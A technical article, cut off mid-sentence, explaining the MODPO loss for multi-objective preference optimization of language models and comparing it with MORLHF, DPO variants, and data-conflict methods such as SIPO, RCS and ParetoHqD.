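Let $h_\pi(x,y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ be the log-ratio of a reply. It is positive if the policy makes the reply more likely than the reference policy does, and zero if the two agree. Solving the formula for the optimal policy $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ for the weighted sum gives

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}(x,y) + \beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x).$$

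The last term depends only on the prompt.

Choose one objective $k$, such as helpfulness, that has a dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$ of pairwise comparisons. Split the weighted sum into $w_k r_k$ and the contribution of all the other objectives, $\mathbf{w}_{-k}^\top\mathbf{r}_{-k}$, and solve for $r_k$:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\, h_{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}(x,y) + \beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x) - \mathbf{w}_{-k}^\top\mathbf{r}_{-k}(x,y)\Big].$$

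Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler who judges only objective $k$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2))$. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the $Z_{\mathbf{w}}$ terms are equal and the subtraction cancels them:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[h_{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}(x,y_1) - h_{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}(x,y_2)\big] - \frac{1}{w_k}\mathbf{w}_{-k}^\top\big[\mathbf{r}_{-k}(x,y_1) - \mathbf{r}_{-k}(x,y_2)\big]\right).$$

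To get a training loss, put the model being trained, $\pi$, in place of $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ and learned reward models $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{-k}$ in place of the true rewards. Then minimize the negative log-probability of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\!\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[h_\pi(x,y_w) - h_\pi(x,y_l)\big] - \frac{1}{w_k}\mathbf{w}_{-k}^\top\big[\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{-k}(x,y_w) - \hat{\mathbf{r}}_{-k}(x,y_l)\big]\right)\right].$$

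As before, $y_w$ is the reply the labeler chose, and its subscript does not refer to the weights. If $w_k = 1$, the other objectives have zero weight and this is the ordinary DPO loss. Otherwise, MODPO replaces DPO's factor $\beta$ with $\beta/w_k$ and subtracts a margin that measures how much better the chosen reply is on the other objectives. The change takes two extra lines of code.

### A worked example

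Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and the preference data are about helpfulness. In one pair, the labeler chose a reply that is 1 point less harmless than the rejected one. The factor $\beta/w_k$ is 0.2 and the margin is $(0.5/0.5)\times(-1) = -1$, so subtracting the margin adds 1 inside the sigmoid.

At the start of training, the model equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero. DPO would therefore assign the label a probability of 0.5, but MODPO assigns it $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. In the MODPO loss, the reply's lower harmlessness accounts for part of the labeler's choice, so the policy has to account for less of it.

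This affects how strongly the pair pushes the model towards the chosen reply. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap in log-ratios has size $(\beta/w_k)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the label. Here that is $0.2 \times 0.27 \approx 0.054$. If the two replies were equally harmless it would be 0.10, and if the chosen reply were 1 point more harmless it would be 0.146. (Plain DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ has a slope of 0.05, but only because it lacks the factor $1/w_k$.)

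The result of training depends on the size of the helpfulness gap. The table shows the exact optimum for a reply that is always 1 point less harmless than the alternative.

| Lead in helpfulness | Labelers who choose it for helpfulness | Lead in the weighted sum | Effect on its odds against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | −0.25 | Divided by 12 |
| 1 | 73% | 0 | Unchanged |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5 | Multiplied by 148 |

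In the middle row, the model leaves both replies at their reference odds. About 73% of labels favour the more helpful reply, each with a slope of 0.054, and the other 27% favour the other reply, each with a slope of 0.146, so the two effects cancel. In the top row, most labelers prefer the reply for helpfulness, but the optimal policy makes it less likely because its advantage in helpfulness is too small to offset the loss in harmlessness.

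### What the equivalence assumes

Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum. The proof uses the fact that subtracting a fixed function from the log-ratio term doesn't restrict which rewards the loss can represent. For any helpfulness reward, some policy makes the expression inside the sigmoid match it, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

The result concerns exact optima. It assumes that labels for objective $k$ follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward models for the other objectives are correct, and that there are enough comparisons to determine the odds between any two replies. An error in a margin reward model affects the optimum no more than it would in MORLHF. At the optimum, the gap in $\beta h_\pi$ between two replies equals $w_k$ times their true gap on objective $k$ plus $\mathbf{w}_{-k}$ times their estimated gaps on the others. A 1-point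 error in the estimated harmlessness gap, at a weight of 0.5, therefore shifts the gap in $\beta h_\pi$ by 0.5 under either method.

The assumption about data is more demanding. Unlike MORLHF, MODPO never samples new replies during training, so it needs little compute but learns only from the pairs already in the dataset.

Because $1-p$ is always positive, a label never pushes the model away from the reply the labeler chose, and the margin only makes the push stronger or weaker. In the worked example, the pushes canceled because the pair had both labels in the right proportions. Preference datasets often have a single label per pair, so the cancellation has to come from similar pairs with opposite labels, and the model has to generalize across them. With few such pairs, a helpful but harmful reply may still become more likely even when its weighted sum is lower than the other reply's.

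### Why MODPO still needs reward models

MODPO doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it still needs $m-1$ reward models for $m$ objectives. When it trains on helpfulness labels, the margin in its loss depends on how much the two responses differ in harmlessness. A helpfulness label contains no information about that difference, and a harmlessness label would give only its direction. The reward models' scores don't depend on the weights or on the model in training, so researchers can score each pair once and reuse the scores for every preference vector.

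For the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a language model as the harmlessness reward model. They trained it with DPO on harmlessness preferences and used $\beta$ times its log-ratio as the reward. It also served as the final model for users who put all the weight on harmlessness.

This by-product was useful because the loss divides by $w_k$ and is undefined at $w_k = 0$. Small positive weights also cause problems. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, a helpfulness label favoring a reply that is 1 point less harmless than the alternative has a starting probability of $\sigma(9) \approx 0.9999$ and almost no slope. A label favoring a reply that is 1 point more harmless has a slope of about 1. Helpfulness labels therefore matter mainly when they agree with the harmlessness model. As $w_k$ approaches 0, the exact optimum correctly ignores helpfulness, but a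 small number of pairs accounts for most of the training signal.

Sometimes no objective has preference data, for example when rules or error detectors supply all the rewards. Zhou and colleagues' workaround is to label pairs at random and move every objective into the margin:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\pi(x,y_w) - h_\pi(x,y_l)\big] - \mathbf{w}^\top\big[\hat{\mathbf{r}}(x,y_w) - \hat{\mathbf{r}}(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

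Random labels favour each reply half the time, so the loss is smallest when the expression inside the sigmoid is zero. That happens when the two replies' gap in $\beta h_\pi$ equals their gap in the weighted sum, which is the condition for the optimal policy. The training signal therefore comes entirely from the reward models. This version also avoids dividing by a small weight.

### Simpler ways to use DPO on several objectives

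Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with two simpler extensions of DPO. One, DPO soups, trains a separate model on each objective and averages the models' parameters in proportion to the objectives' weights. With two objectives, two training runs are enough for any number of preference vectors. If a model's logits were a linear function of its parameters, averaging would give the same next-token probabilities as multi-objective decoding. They aren't, so the result is an approximation with no general guarantee.

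The other extension, DPO loss weighting, gave reply A a lead of 0.51 instead of 1.5 in the earlier example. MODPO gives the correct lead of 1.5. Reply A is 4 points ahead on the first objective and 1 point behind on the second. When MODPO trains on the first objective's labels, the optimum satisfies $2\beta\,\Delta h + 1 = 4$, where $\Delta h$ is the gap in log-ratios, so $\beta\,\Delta h = 1.5$.

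Loss weights can also lose much of their effect when the datasets contain different prompts. If one dataset has only safety questions and the other only everyday requests, no response pair has both kinds of label. An unrestricted model could then minimize each loss separately, so the optimum would be the same for any positive weights. In practice the weights still have some effect, because training on either kind of prompt updates the same parameters.

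*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes loss weighting for this lack of joint supervision, arguing that models trained on separate safety data learn to give uninformative refusals. DPO on safety data alone raised their model's harmless rate from 46.7% to 90.4% but lowered its helpfulness win rate from 50% to 35.9%. Their remedy is to change the training prompts instead of the loss.

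Loss weighting has nevertheless returned in newer methods. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses it as part of the loss for a single adjustable model. During training, the current model writes two replies to each prompt, each objective's reward model picks the better one, and the method sums the DPO losses using the user's weights. Every pair therefore has a label for every objective, which solves the problem of separate prompts.

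But the weighted loss ignores how much the replies differ on each objective. Suppose the helpfulness model always picks reply A and the harmlessness model always picks reply B, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The loss on this pair is smallest when $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta h) = 0.8$, whether A is slightly or much more helpful than B. MODPO's margin would differ between the two cases.

### The original experiments

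Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks, using 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. The safety task used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Its labelers judged each pair of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The weight on helpfulness ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

The other task was long-form question answering, using data Wu and colleagues had collected for their work on fine-grained feedback. The researchers combined overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness, one at a time. The weight on overall preference was 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.

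For safety they ran the comparison with both simulated and real feedback. In the simulated version, two public reward models relabeled all the pairs and later scored the trained models. This gives a clean test of optimization, because the scores used for evaluation are the same ones that generated the labels. The real version used the human labels, with GPT-4 judging harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judging helpfulness. (GPT-4's content policy ruled out asking it which reply to a harmful prompt was more helpful.)

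With simulated feedback, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to optimize with reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing, which takes little exploration. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods' models moved about equally far from the reference policy for the reward they gained. At $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO's lead in reward was larger, but its models also moved somewhat further from the reference policy.

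MODPO also beat DPO soups and loss weighting at both settings. The comparison included best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates $n$ replies and returns the one with the highest weighted score. Here $n$ was 64 or 128, so each answer took far more compute to produce.

With real feedback on safety, MODPO's front of win rates was again better than MORLHF's. In question answering, MODPO did better than MORLHF for all three pairs of objectives, most clearly for relevance and factuality. The reward models for relevance and factuality give +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, and Zhou and colleagues think that mixing these abrupt rewards with a continuous preference score made reinforcement learning noisier.

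MODPO also performed best in two experiments with three objectives. In one, which used only rule-based rewards, a model could raise both factuality and completeness by copying passages from the source text, so the two objectives conflicted little. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced completeness with overall preference in the other experiment. Some of the two-objective models had also learned to copy passages when the weight on factuality or completeness was high.

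The savings in compute were large. The figures below are GPU hours for training one language model.

| Task | MODPO | MORLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 | 3.6 |

Both methods still need one training run per preference vector. At these rates, six safety models would take 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF.

The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on computation. No humans evaluated the trained models. In question answering, the results were scored by the reward models used in training or close relatives of them, so a model could raise its score by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers tested each model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results that lay on a Pareto front, so the plots show what each method can reach with a well-chosen checkpoint rather than what a typical run delivers.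 The MORLHF baseline used a 2023 implementation of PPO, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Later comparisons with MORLHF

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, reran MODPO and MORLHF on Llama-2 7B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Because these two methods need so much compute, they used five preference vectors for each and 11 for the other methods. MODPO reached a hypervolume of 0.507 in 514 GPU hours, while MORLHF reached 0.378 in 2,273. MORLHF thus took 4.4 times as long, a somewhat higher ratio than in the original work. Their own method, which fine-tunes on a small selection of high-scoring replies, reached 0.753 in 56 GPU hours.

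Part of MODPO's advantage here reflects how badly the MORLHF training went. Gu and colleagues counted a reply as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times. By this measure, 35% of MORLHF's replies had collapsed, compared with 14% of MODPO's and 19% of the base model's. Since reinforcement learning made the text worse than the base model's, this run is a poor stand-in for the theoretical optimum, though it does illustrate the instability that MODPO was meant to avoid.

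Gu and colleagues also found that MODPO covered the Pareto front poorly, most visibly when summarizing Reddit posts. They attribute this to the dominance of the primary objective, the one whose preference labels MODPO trains on. This fits how the loss works on limited data, because every label pushes towards the reply that is better on the primary objective and the margin only adjusts the strength of the push. But it doesn't hold at the exact optimum, where the primary objective has only the influence its weight gives it.

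Gu and colleagues did not test the explanation by swapping the objectives. Zhou and colleagues had swapped them on the safety task, with helpfulness as the primary objective in some runs and harmlessness in others, and got similar fronts. Their dataset judged the same pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness and included prompts where harmlessness varied widely, which probably made the margin more informative.

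### Does MODPO beat plain DPO?

The results are more mixed when MODPO is compared with DPO. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran MODPO with its official code and equal weights. The harmlessness data came from a safety dataset, and the helpfulness data came from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, both general-purpose datasets. The DPO baseline was trained on the objectives one after another. The table gives the share of harmless replies to adversarial prompts, the win rate for helpfulness, and the average of the two.

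| Model and helpfulness data | DPO: harmless | DPO: helpful | DPO: average | MODPO: harmless | MODPO: helpful | MODPO: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 66.53 | 72.29 | 69.41 | 49.50 | 79.00 | 64.25 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 71.24 | 59.24 | 65.24 | 48.46 | 67.95 | 58.21 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 50.96 | 74.16 | 62.56 | 62.23 | 61.25 | 61.74 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 45.07 | 69.05 | 57.06 | 66.23 | 70.27 | 68.25 |

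DPO has a higher average than MODPO in three of the four rows. When Lin and colleagues added truthfulness as a third objective, MODPO had the higher average in all four settings. Its lead was small with Llama-3 and UltraFeedback (64.55 against 63.55) and larger with Mistral and UltraFeedback (63.81 against 55.52).

An average is a questionable way to judge a method designed to produce a front. Neither MODPO nor DPO dominates the other in the first three rows. In the top row, for example, MODPO is more helpful and DPO is more harmless. MODPO dominates DPO in the last row. A different weight might have moved MODPO to a more balanced point on Llama-3, but Lin and colleagues tested only one weight.

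The difference in data may matter more. The original experiments used BeaverTails, which has both judgements for each pair, whereas Lin and colleagues took the two objectives from separate datasets. If they trained MODPO on UltraFeedback pairs, its harmlessness model was mostly comparing replies to harmless requests. The harmlessness scores of the two replies in a pair would then be nearly equal, and the loss would be close to that of ordinary DPO on helpfulness.

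The Llama-3 scores are consistent with this. DPO on helpfulness alone had a win rate of 77.2% and a harmless rate of 38.5%, and MODPO's scores were fairly close, at 79.0% and 49.5%. The Mistral scores are harder to explain, because MODPO raised Mistral's harmless rate from 20.2% before training to more than 60% on both datasets.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues added their own technique to MODPO. The technique confines the updates for a new objective to directions in parameter space that have little effect on an earlier one. On Llama-3 and HelpSteer2, it raised the harmless rate from 48.5% to 79.3% and the helpfulness win rate from 68.0% to 71.0%. These gains suggest that the original MODPO model was far from Pareto optimal on these measures, and that its low average was due more to training than to the weighted sum.

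*AMoPO* (2025) reports another unfavourable result for MODPO. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MODPO did no better than SimPO across several quality dimensions. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference policy, and here it optimized a single objective. The paper concludes that MODPO's mechanism makes it hard to align several dimensions. But SimPO and MODPO differ in more than the number of objectives, so the comparison can't show that the margin is the cause.

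### Different methods under the same name

Some results published under the name "MODPO" come from a different algorithm. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that MODPO beat MORLHF on Llama-2 7B, with an average win rate of 69.0% against 63.8% on Anthropic's data and 34.1% against 31.4% on UltraFeedback. It used 406 GPU hours, compared with 1,892 for MORLHF. But the implementation was CDPO, from work on controllable preference optimization, which uses special tokens in the prompt to tell the model which objectives to pursue. These figures support the general claim that DPO-style training takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but they don't test the loss derived above.

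The same confusion affects MO-ODPO, a later method that applies DPO to fresh samples from a model with the preference vector in its prompt. According to Lee and colleagues, MO-ODPO labels the reply with the higher weighted sum as preferred and applies the ordinary DPO loss. Xie and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own method, which labels the pair separately for each objective and weights the resulting losses. The two versions behave differently whenever the objectives favour different replies. If A is far more helpful than B and slightly less harmless, then at equal weights the first version pushes the model towards A, while in the second the gradients of the two losses cancel at the reference policy.

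When Lee and colleagues reran MO-ODPO on Llama-2 7B, training only a small set of added parameters, the models for different preference vectors scored similarly. More training improved the scores slightly without spreading them out. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to their setting, because the original work obtained a wide front with a larger model, training all its parameters for longer. Labels based on the weighted sum change with the preference vector only if the model already produces pairs in which one reply is better on one objective and worse on another. If it rarely does, the labels are nearly the same for every vector, and training does little to make the model behave differently for each.

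## Resolving conflicts in the preference data

MODPO changes the loss but not the preference data. Other researchers change the data because they think contradictory training pairs limit what any loss can achieve. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a pair conflicting when each reply is better on at least one objective. It reports that 54% of pairs conflict in BeaverTails, the safety dataset from the original MODPO experiments. In HelpSteer, a general-purpose dataset, the share was 12% with three quality ratings and 18% with five.

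### One pair with opposite labels

Suppose reply A is more helpful and reply B is more harmless. Let $q = \sigma(\beta\,\Delta h)$ be the probability DPO assigns to a preference for A, where $\Delta h$ is A's log-ratio minus B's. The helpfulness label adds a loss of $-\log q$ and the harmlessness label adds $-\log(1-q)$. Their slopes with respect to $\beta\,\Delta h$ are $q-1$ and $q$. The first is negative, so it pushes the model towards A, and the second is positive, so it pushes the model towards B. Weighting the two losses gives

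$$w_1(q-1) + w_2\,q = q - w_1.$$

The slope is zero at $q = w_1$, which is why the loss in the earlier example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, has its optimum at 0.8.

Both losses are positive and only their gradients point in opposite directions, which is why the pair has a definite optimum. Li and colleagues describe the losses as negatives of each other, which is not strictly accurate.

If both labels favoured A, the slope would be $q-1$ for any weights. So under loss weighting, the weights matter only for conflicting pairs, and a dataset without such pairs would have the same optimum for every preference vector.

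### Changing the share of conflicts

To measure how much conflicting pairs hurt the results, Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted. They trained Alpaca-7B with MODPO and with DPO soups, on helpfulness and harmlessness from BeaverTails and on correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer. In every case, the Pareto front was lower when more pairs conflicted. At 90%, the front from DPO soups was close to the untrained model's scores.

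Fewer conflicts also generally made the fronts narrower. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because the data became less varied, but a more direct explanation applies to DPO soups, which averages two models. Without conflicts, the two sets of labels are identical, so the two models are the same. With 90% conflicts, the labels are nearly opposite, so the models move in opposite directions and their average is close to the starting point.

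### SIPO: writing a better third reply

Li and colleagues don't want to discard conflicting pairs, because there are too many of them. Their method, SIPO, has the model write a third reply that beats both originals on every objective.

1. Train one model per objective with DPO.
2. For each prompt with a conflicting pair, sample new replies by multi-objective decoding at several preference vectors.
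3. Have the model suggest how to improve each reply on both objectives, then rewrite it accordingly.
4. Score the replies with the rewards implied by the DPO models' own probabilities. Keep a new reply only if it beats both originals on every score, and if several do, keep the one with the highest average.
5. Fine-tune each single-objective model to prefer the new reply to both originals, then combine the models by multi-objective decoding.

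The new pairs have the same label for every objective. Li and colleagues call the new replies Pareto optimal, although a reply that beats two particular replies dominates only those two.

With Llama-2 7B, SIPO's front lay above those of MODPO, DPO soups, loss weighting and plain multi-objective decoding on both datasets. On BeaverTails, the average gains were 2.1 points in the helpfulness reward and 3.0 in the harmlessness reward. Decoding accounts for part of the lead, since plain multi-objective decoding already beat the three DPO-based methods, but the new data also greatly improved DPO soups. SIPO brought no improvement when Li and colleagues applied it to pairs that didn't conflict, which supports their view that conflicts were the problem.

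The filter in step 4 doesn't always work as defined. On BeaverTails, separate reward models scored the new replies as far more harmless than the originals, but on average 0.4 points less helpful than the originals that labelers had preferred for helpfulness. So at least some of the new replies didn't dominate both originals. Still, removing the filter hurt the results more than removing the rewriting step.

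### Keeping pairs on which the objectives agree

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred reply scores higher on every objective. They prove that in MODPO the two objectives' contributions to the gradient agree exactly when the pair is consistent. The proof covers the gradient from a single pair, so it can't guarantee that the trained model improves on every objective. On inconsistent pairs the disagreement weakens the update, which is also how MODPO takes account of the second objective.

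They first tested plain selection. Starting from a Llama 3 model already trained for harmlessness, they added helpfulness using different parts of UltraFeedback.

| Pairs used to add helpfulness | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but added little helpfulness, possibly because too few pairs remained. Xu and colleagues therefore developed Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), which creates new consistent pairs.

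1. Sample eight replies to each prompt and add the two originals.
2. Score all ten on every objective with reward models.
3. Discard every pairing in which neither reply wins on all objectives.
4. From the rest, choose the pair with the largest gap in the weighted sum and train on it with ordinary DPO. When adding an objective to a model already trained on others, choose the largest gap on the new objective instead.

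The table shows results for training on both objectives at once, with equal weights and a mixture of safety data and UltraFeedback.

| Method | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% | 63.6% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| DPO on new pairs, chosen by weighted sum alone | 94.0% | 70.1% | 82.0% |
| RCS | 96.3% | 77.0% | 86.7% |

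RCS beats the original data by 23 points on average. About 18 of those points come from sampling and scoring new replies, as the third row shows, and the consistency rule adds the other 4.6. In a separate test that added helpfulness to the harmlessness-trained model, the rule raised the harmless rate from 70.0% to 84.2% but lowered the win rate from 69.6% to 62.9%, so there it mostly traded helpfulness for harmlessness.

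### ParetoHqD: a direction instead of a sum

ParetoHqD, by Gu and colleagues, avoids preference pairs altogether by fine-tuning a model to imitate a small set of replies chosen for each preference vector. It does not choose them by the weighted sum of their scores, because very different replies can have the same total. With weights of (0.3, 0.7), for example, scores of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.5) both give 0.62.

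ParetoHqD trains in two stages and represents the preference as a direction. If each of two scores runs from 0 to 1, the direction is a ray from the ideal point (1, 1) through the preference vector. For the vector (0.3, 0.7), the ray also passes through (0.65, 0.85), and the two scores of every reply on it fall short of 1 in the ratio 7 to 3.

1. Score every reply in the dataset and collect those that no other reply dominates. Remove them, collect the next layer in the same way, and continue until there are enough. For each preference vector, fine-tune a copy of the model on the 100 collected replies closest to its ray.
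2. To reduce overfitting, take the models for the two extreme preferences and the balanced one, and have each answer 10,000 prompts. Collect the replies near the front of each new set, and fine-tune every model further on the 50 closest to its ray, drawn from the set that best matches its preference.

The baselines in the comparison on Anthropic's data included MODPO and MORLHF. They also included rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of models trained by reinforcement learning, and Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired scores in the prompt.

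| Method | Hypervolume | GPU hours | Collapsed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.361 | 924 | 31% |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.355 | 924 | 50% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 132 | 42% |
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 56 | 7% |

ParetoHqD also had the best front on Reddit summaries and did well when humour was added as a third objective.

The scores need some caution because the same reward models selected the training data and graded the results, and those for helpfulness and harmlessness were built on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. ParetoHqD also compares replies across different prompts. Replies to harmless everyday questions can score well on both objectives, so such questions may be overrepresented near the front and difficult requests left out.

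### Do weighted sums make language collapse?

Gu and colleagues attribute the collapsed replies, which are very short or repetitive, to linear scalarization, though their own comparison suggests a different cause. They argue that a weighted sum mixes replies reflecting different preferences, so the model learns conflicting patterns.

| Training data for Llama-2 7B | Collapsed replies |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.6% |
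| The whole dataset | 35.7% |
| 100 replies with the highest weighted sum | 6.7% |
| 100 replies near the front, closest to the ray | 6.1% |

A weighted sum can't explain the 35.7% collapse rate, because that rate came from training on the whole dataset, with no selection. When a weighted sum was used to select the data, collapse was almost as rare as with the ray. Gu and colleagues argue that a small set of top-ranked examples exposes the model to fewer conflicts. Such a set also exposes it to fewer bad replies, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

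The ray's clearer benefit is coverage. Weighted sums chose largely the same replies for neighbouring preference vectors, so the resulting models behaved alike.

### Does conflict in the data predict a trade-off?

If conflicting pairs cause the difficulty, objectives that rarely conflict should be easy to improve together. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) by training MODPO on helpfulness and one other quality at a time. On HelpSteer, which has human ratings, the prediction held fairly well. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted in 2.7% of pairs, and both improved at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77% of pairs, and no weight improved both.

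UltraFeedback, which has ratings from GPT-4, did not fit the pattern. Helpfulness conflicted with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following in only 16% to 19% of pairs, yet no weight improved both objectives in any of the three cases. Tsoi and Dönmez found that the trained models had become long-winded and repetitive, with some averaging about 970 words per reply. Blocking repetition during generation raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15, so much of the apparent trade-off came from degenerate text.

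### What disappears with the conflicting pairs

Dropping conflicts can remove the examples that show a model how to make a trade-off. Xu and colleagues give three replies to the question of whether siblings should be allowed to marry.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted sum (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the genetic risks and the law | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
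| Mentions past customs and advises against it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Briefly says no | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

In the only consistent pair, the first reply is preferred to the second. Someone who puts 90% of the weight on harmlessness would want the brief refusal, but RCS would train on the same pair for that person as for everyone else. With more candidates, the weights could determine which of several consistent pairs is used, but the preferred reply would not be worse on either objective in any of them.

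Xu and colleagues address this by adding back some slightly inconsistent pairs. When these amounted to 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 71.1% to 73.0% and the harmless rate fell from 84.4% to 82.1%. At 20%, the rates were 74.3% and 75.0%. Changing the share of inconsistent pairs thus adjusts the trade-off between the objectives. To address dependence on the reward model used to select pairs, they tried four, and all four gave a better average than the original data.

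Other researchers object to filtering more generally. In a toy example from *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), policies trained only on non-conflicting pairs missed large parts of the Pareto front. *GPDPO* (2026) criticizes a related filter in reinforcement learning, which drops a reply if it is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another, so whether a reply is kept depends on the rest of its group. A reply scoring (0.6, 0.5) is kept if the average is (0.5, 0.4) but dropped if the average is (0.5, 0.6), even if it dominates some of the other replies. *GPDPO* recovers those dominance relations and trains on them as preferences.

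In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep conflicting pairs when they are informative. Their method collects a label for one objective at a time, favouring cases where the label is predicted to contradict the model's current preference. With Llama 3.2 3B and 1,800 labels, it raised the reward on the worse of two safety objectives to 7.66, compared with 3.79 for random selection. They also found that excluding all conflicts could make alignment worse. With five objectives, their method did only slightly better than random selection.

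### The middle and the ends of the front

RCS produces a Pareto front with high scores on both objectives but a narrow range. As the weight on harmlessness fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the harmless rate fell only from 97.5% to 93.8%, while the helpfulness win rate rose from 71.1% to 78.8%. The models at both ends of the front beat the single-objective models trained on the original data, even on the objective each of those was trained for.

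The tests help explain why RCS did so well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Xu and colleagues measured harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary instructions, so a model could do well by refusing the harmful requests and answering the ordinary ones. We can learn little from these tests about how RCS handles a question such as how thieves steal cars, where a more detailed answer may be both more useful and more dangerous.

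SIPO also works mainly by raising the front, since it trains every single-objective model to prefer the same new replies. ParetoHqD improves the ends of the front more, because each preference vector has its own training set and the extreme vectors get replies that are strong on one objective. A method can also produce a wide front without removing conflicts. Xie and colleagues kept the conflicting labels and added a term that makes replies to different preference vectors easier to tell apart. On safety data, this gave a hypervolume of 2.70, compared with 1.54 for MO-ODPO.

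## Whether a weighted sum can miss acceptable trade-offs

Gu and colleagues use a ray instead of a weighted sum in ParetoHqD partly because they consider linear scalarization unsuitable for a concave Pareto front, where only the ends maximize a weighted sum. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues had already made this point about reinforcement learning in general in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021). Yet Zhong and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, weighted sums recover a language model's entire front. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for reinforcement learning in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024).

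The objection and the theorems can both be right because they apply to different sets of policies. The objection holds when the options are a fixed list of outcomes. The theorems concern the average scores of policies that may choose between outcomes at random.

### Supported points

A point on the Pareto front is supported if it maximizes the weighted sum for some preference vector. With two objectives, all score combinations with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. As this line slides towards higher scores, the last achievable point it touches is the maximum.

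If the front bulges outwards, which this literature calls convex, every point on it is the last one the line touches for some slope. If the front has a dent, which the literature calls concave, the points inside the dent are never the last ones touched, because the line always touches one of the dent's two edges later.

The Pareto front in the A/B/C example has a dent if B's rewards fall from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.4) while A stays at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1). B is still Pareto optimal among the three replies because neither A nor C dominates it. But no preference vector makes B the best reply, because B's weighted sum is always 0.4, while A's is $w_1$ and C's is $1-w_1$, and one of those is always at least 0.5. The range of $w_1$ for which B is best narrows as B's rewards fall. It runs from 0.45 to 0.55 when B's rewards are (0.55, 0.55) and disappears when they fall below (0.5, 0.5).

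Someone may still want an unsupported point. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner might choose the mixed site to partly satisfy clients with different needs, even if no pair of mineral prices would make it the most profitable.

### How randomizing fills the dent

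Now suppose a model follows policy $\pi_A$, which always gives reply A, with probability $p$, and otherwise follows $\pi_C$, which always gives C. Its average scores are

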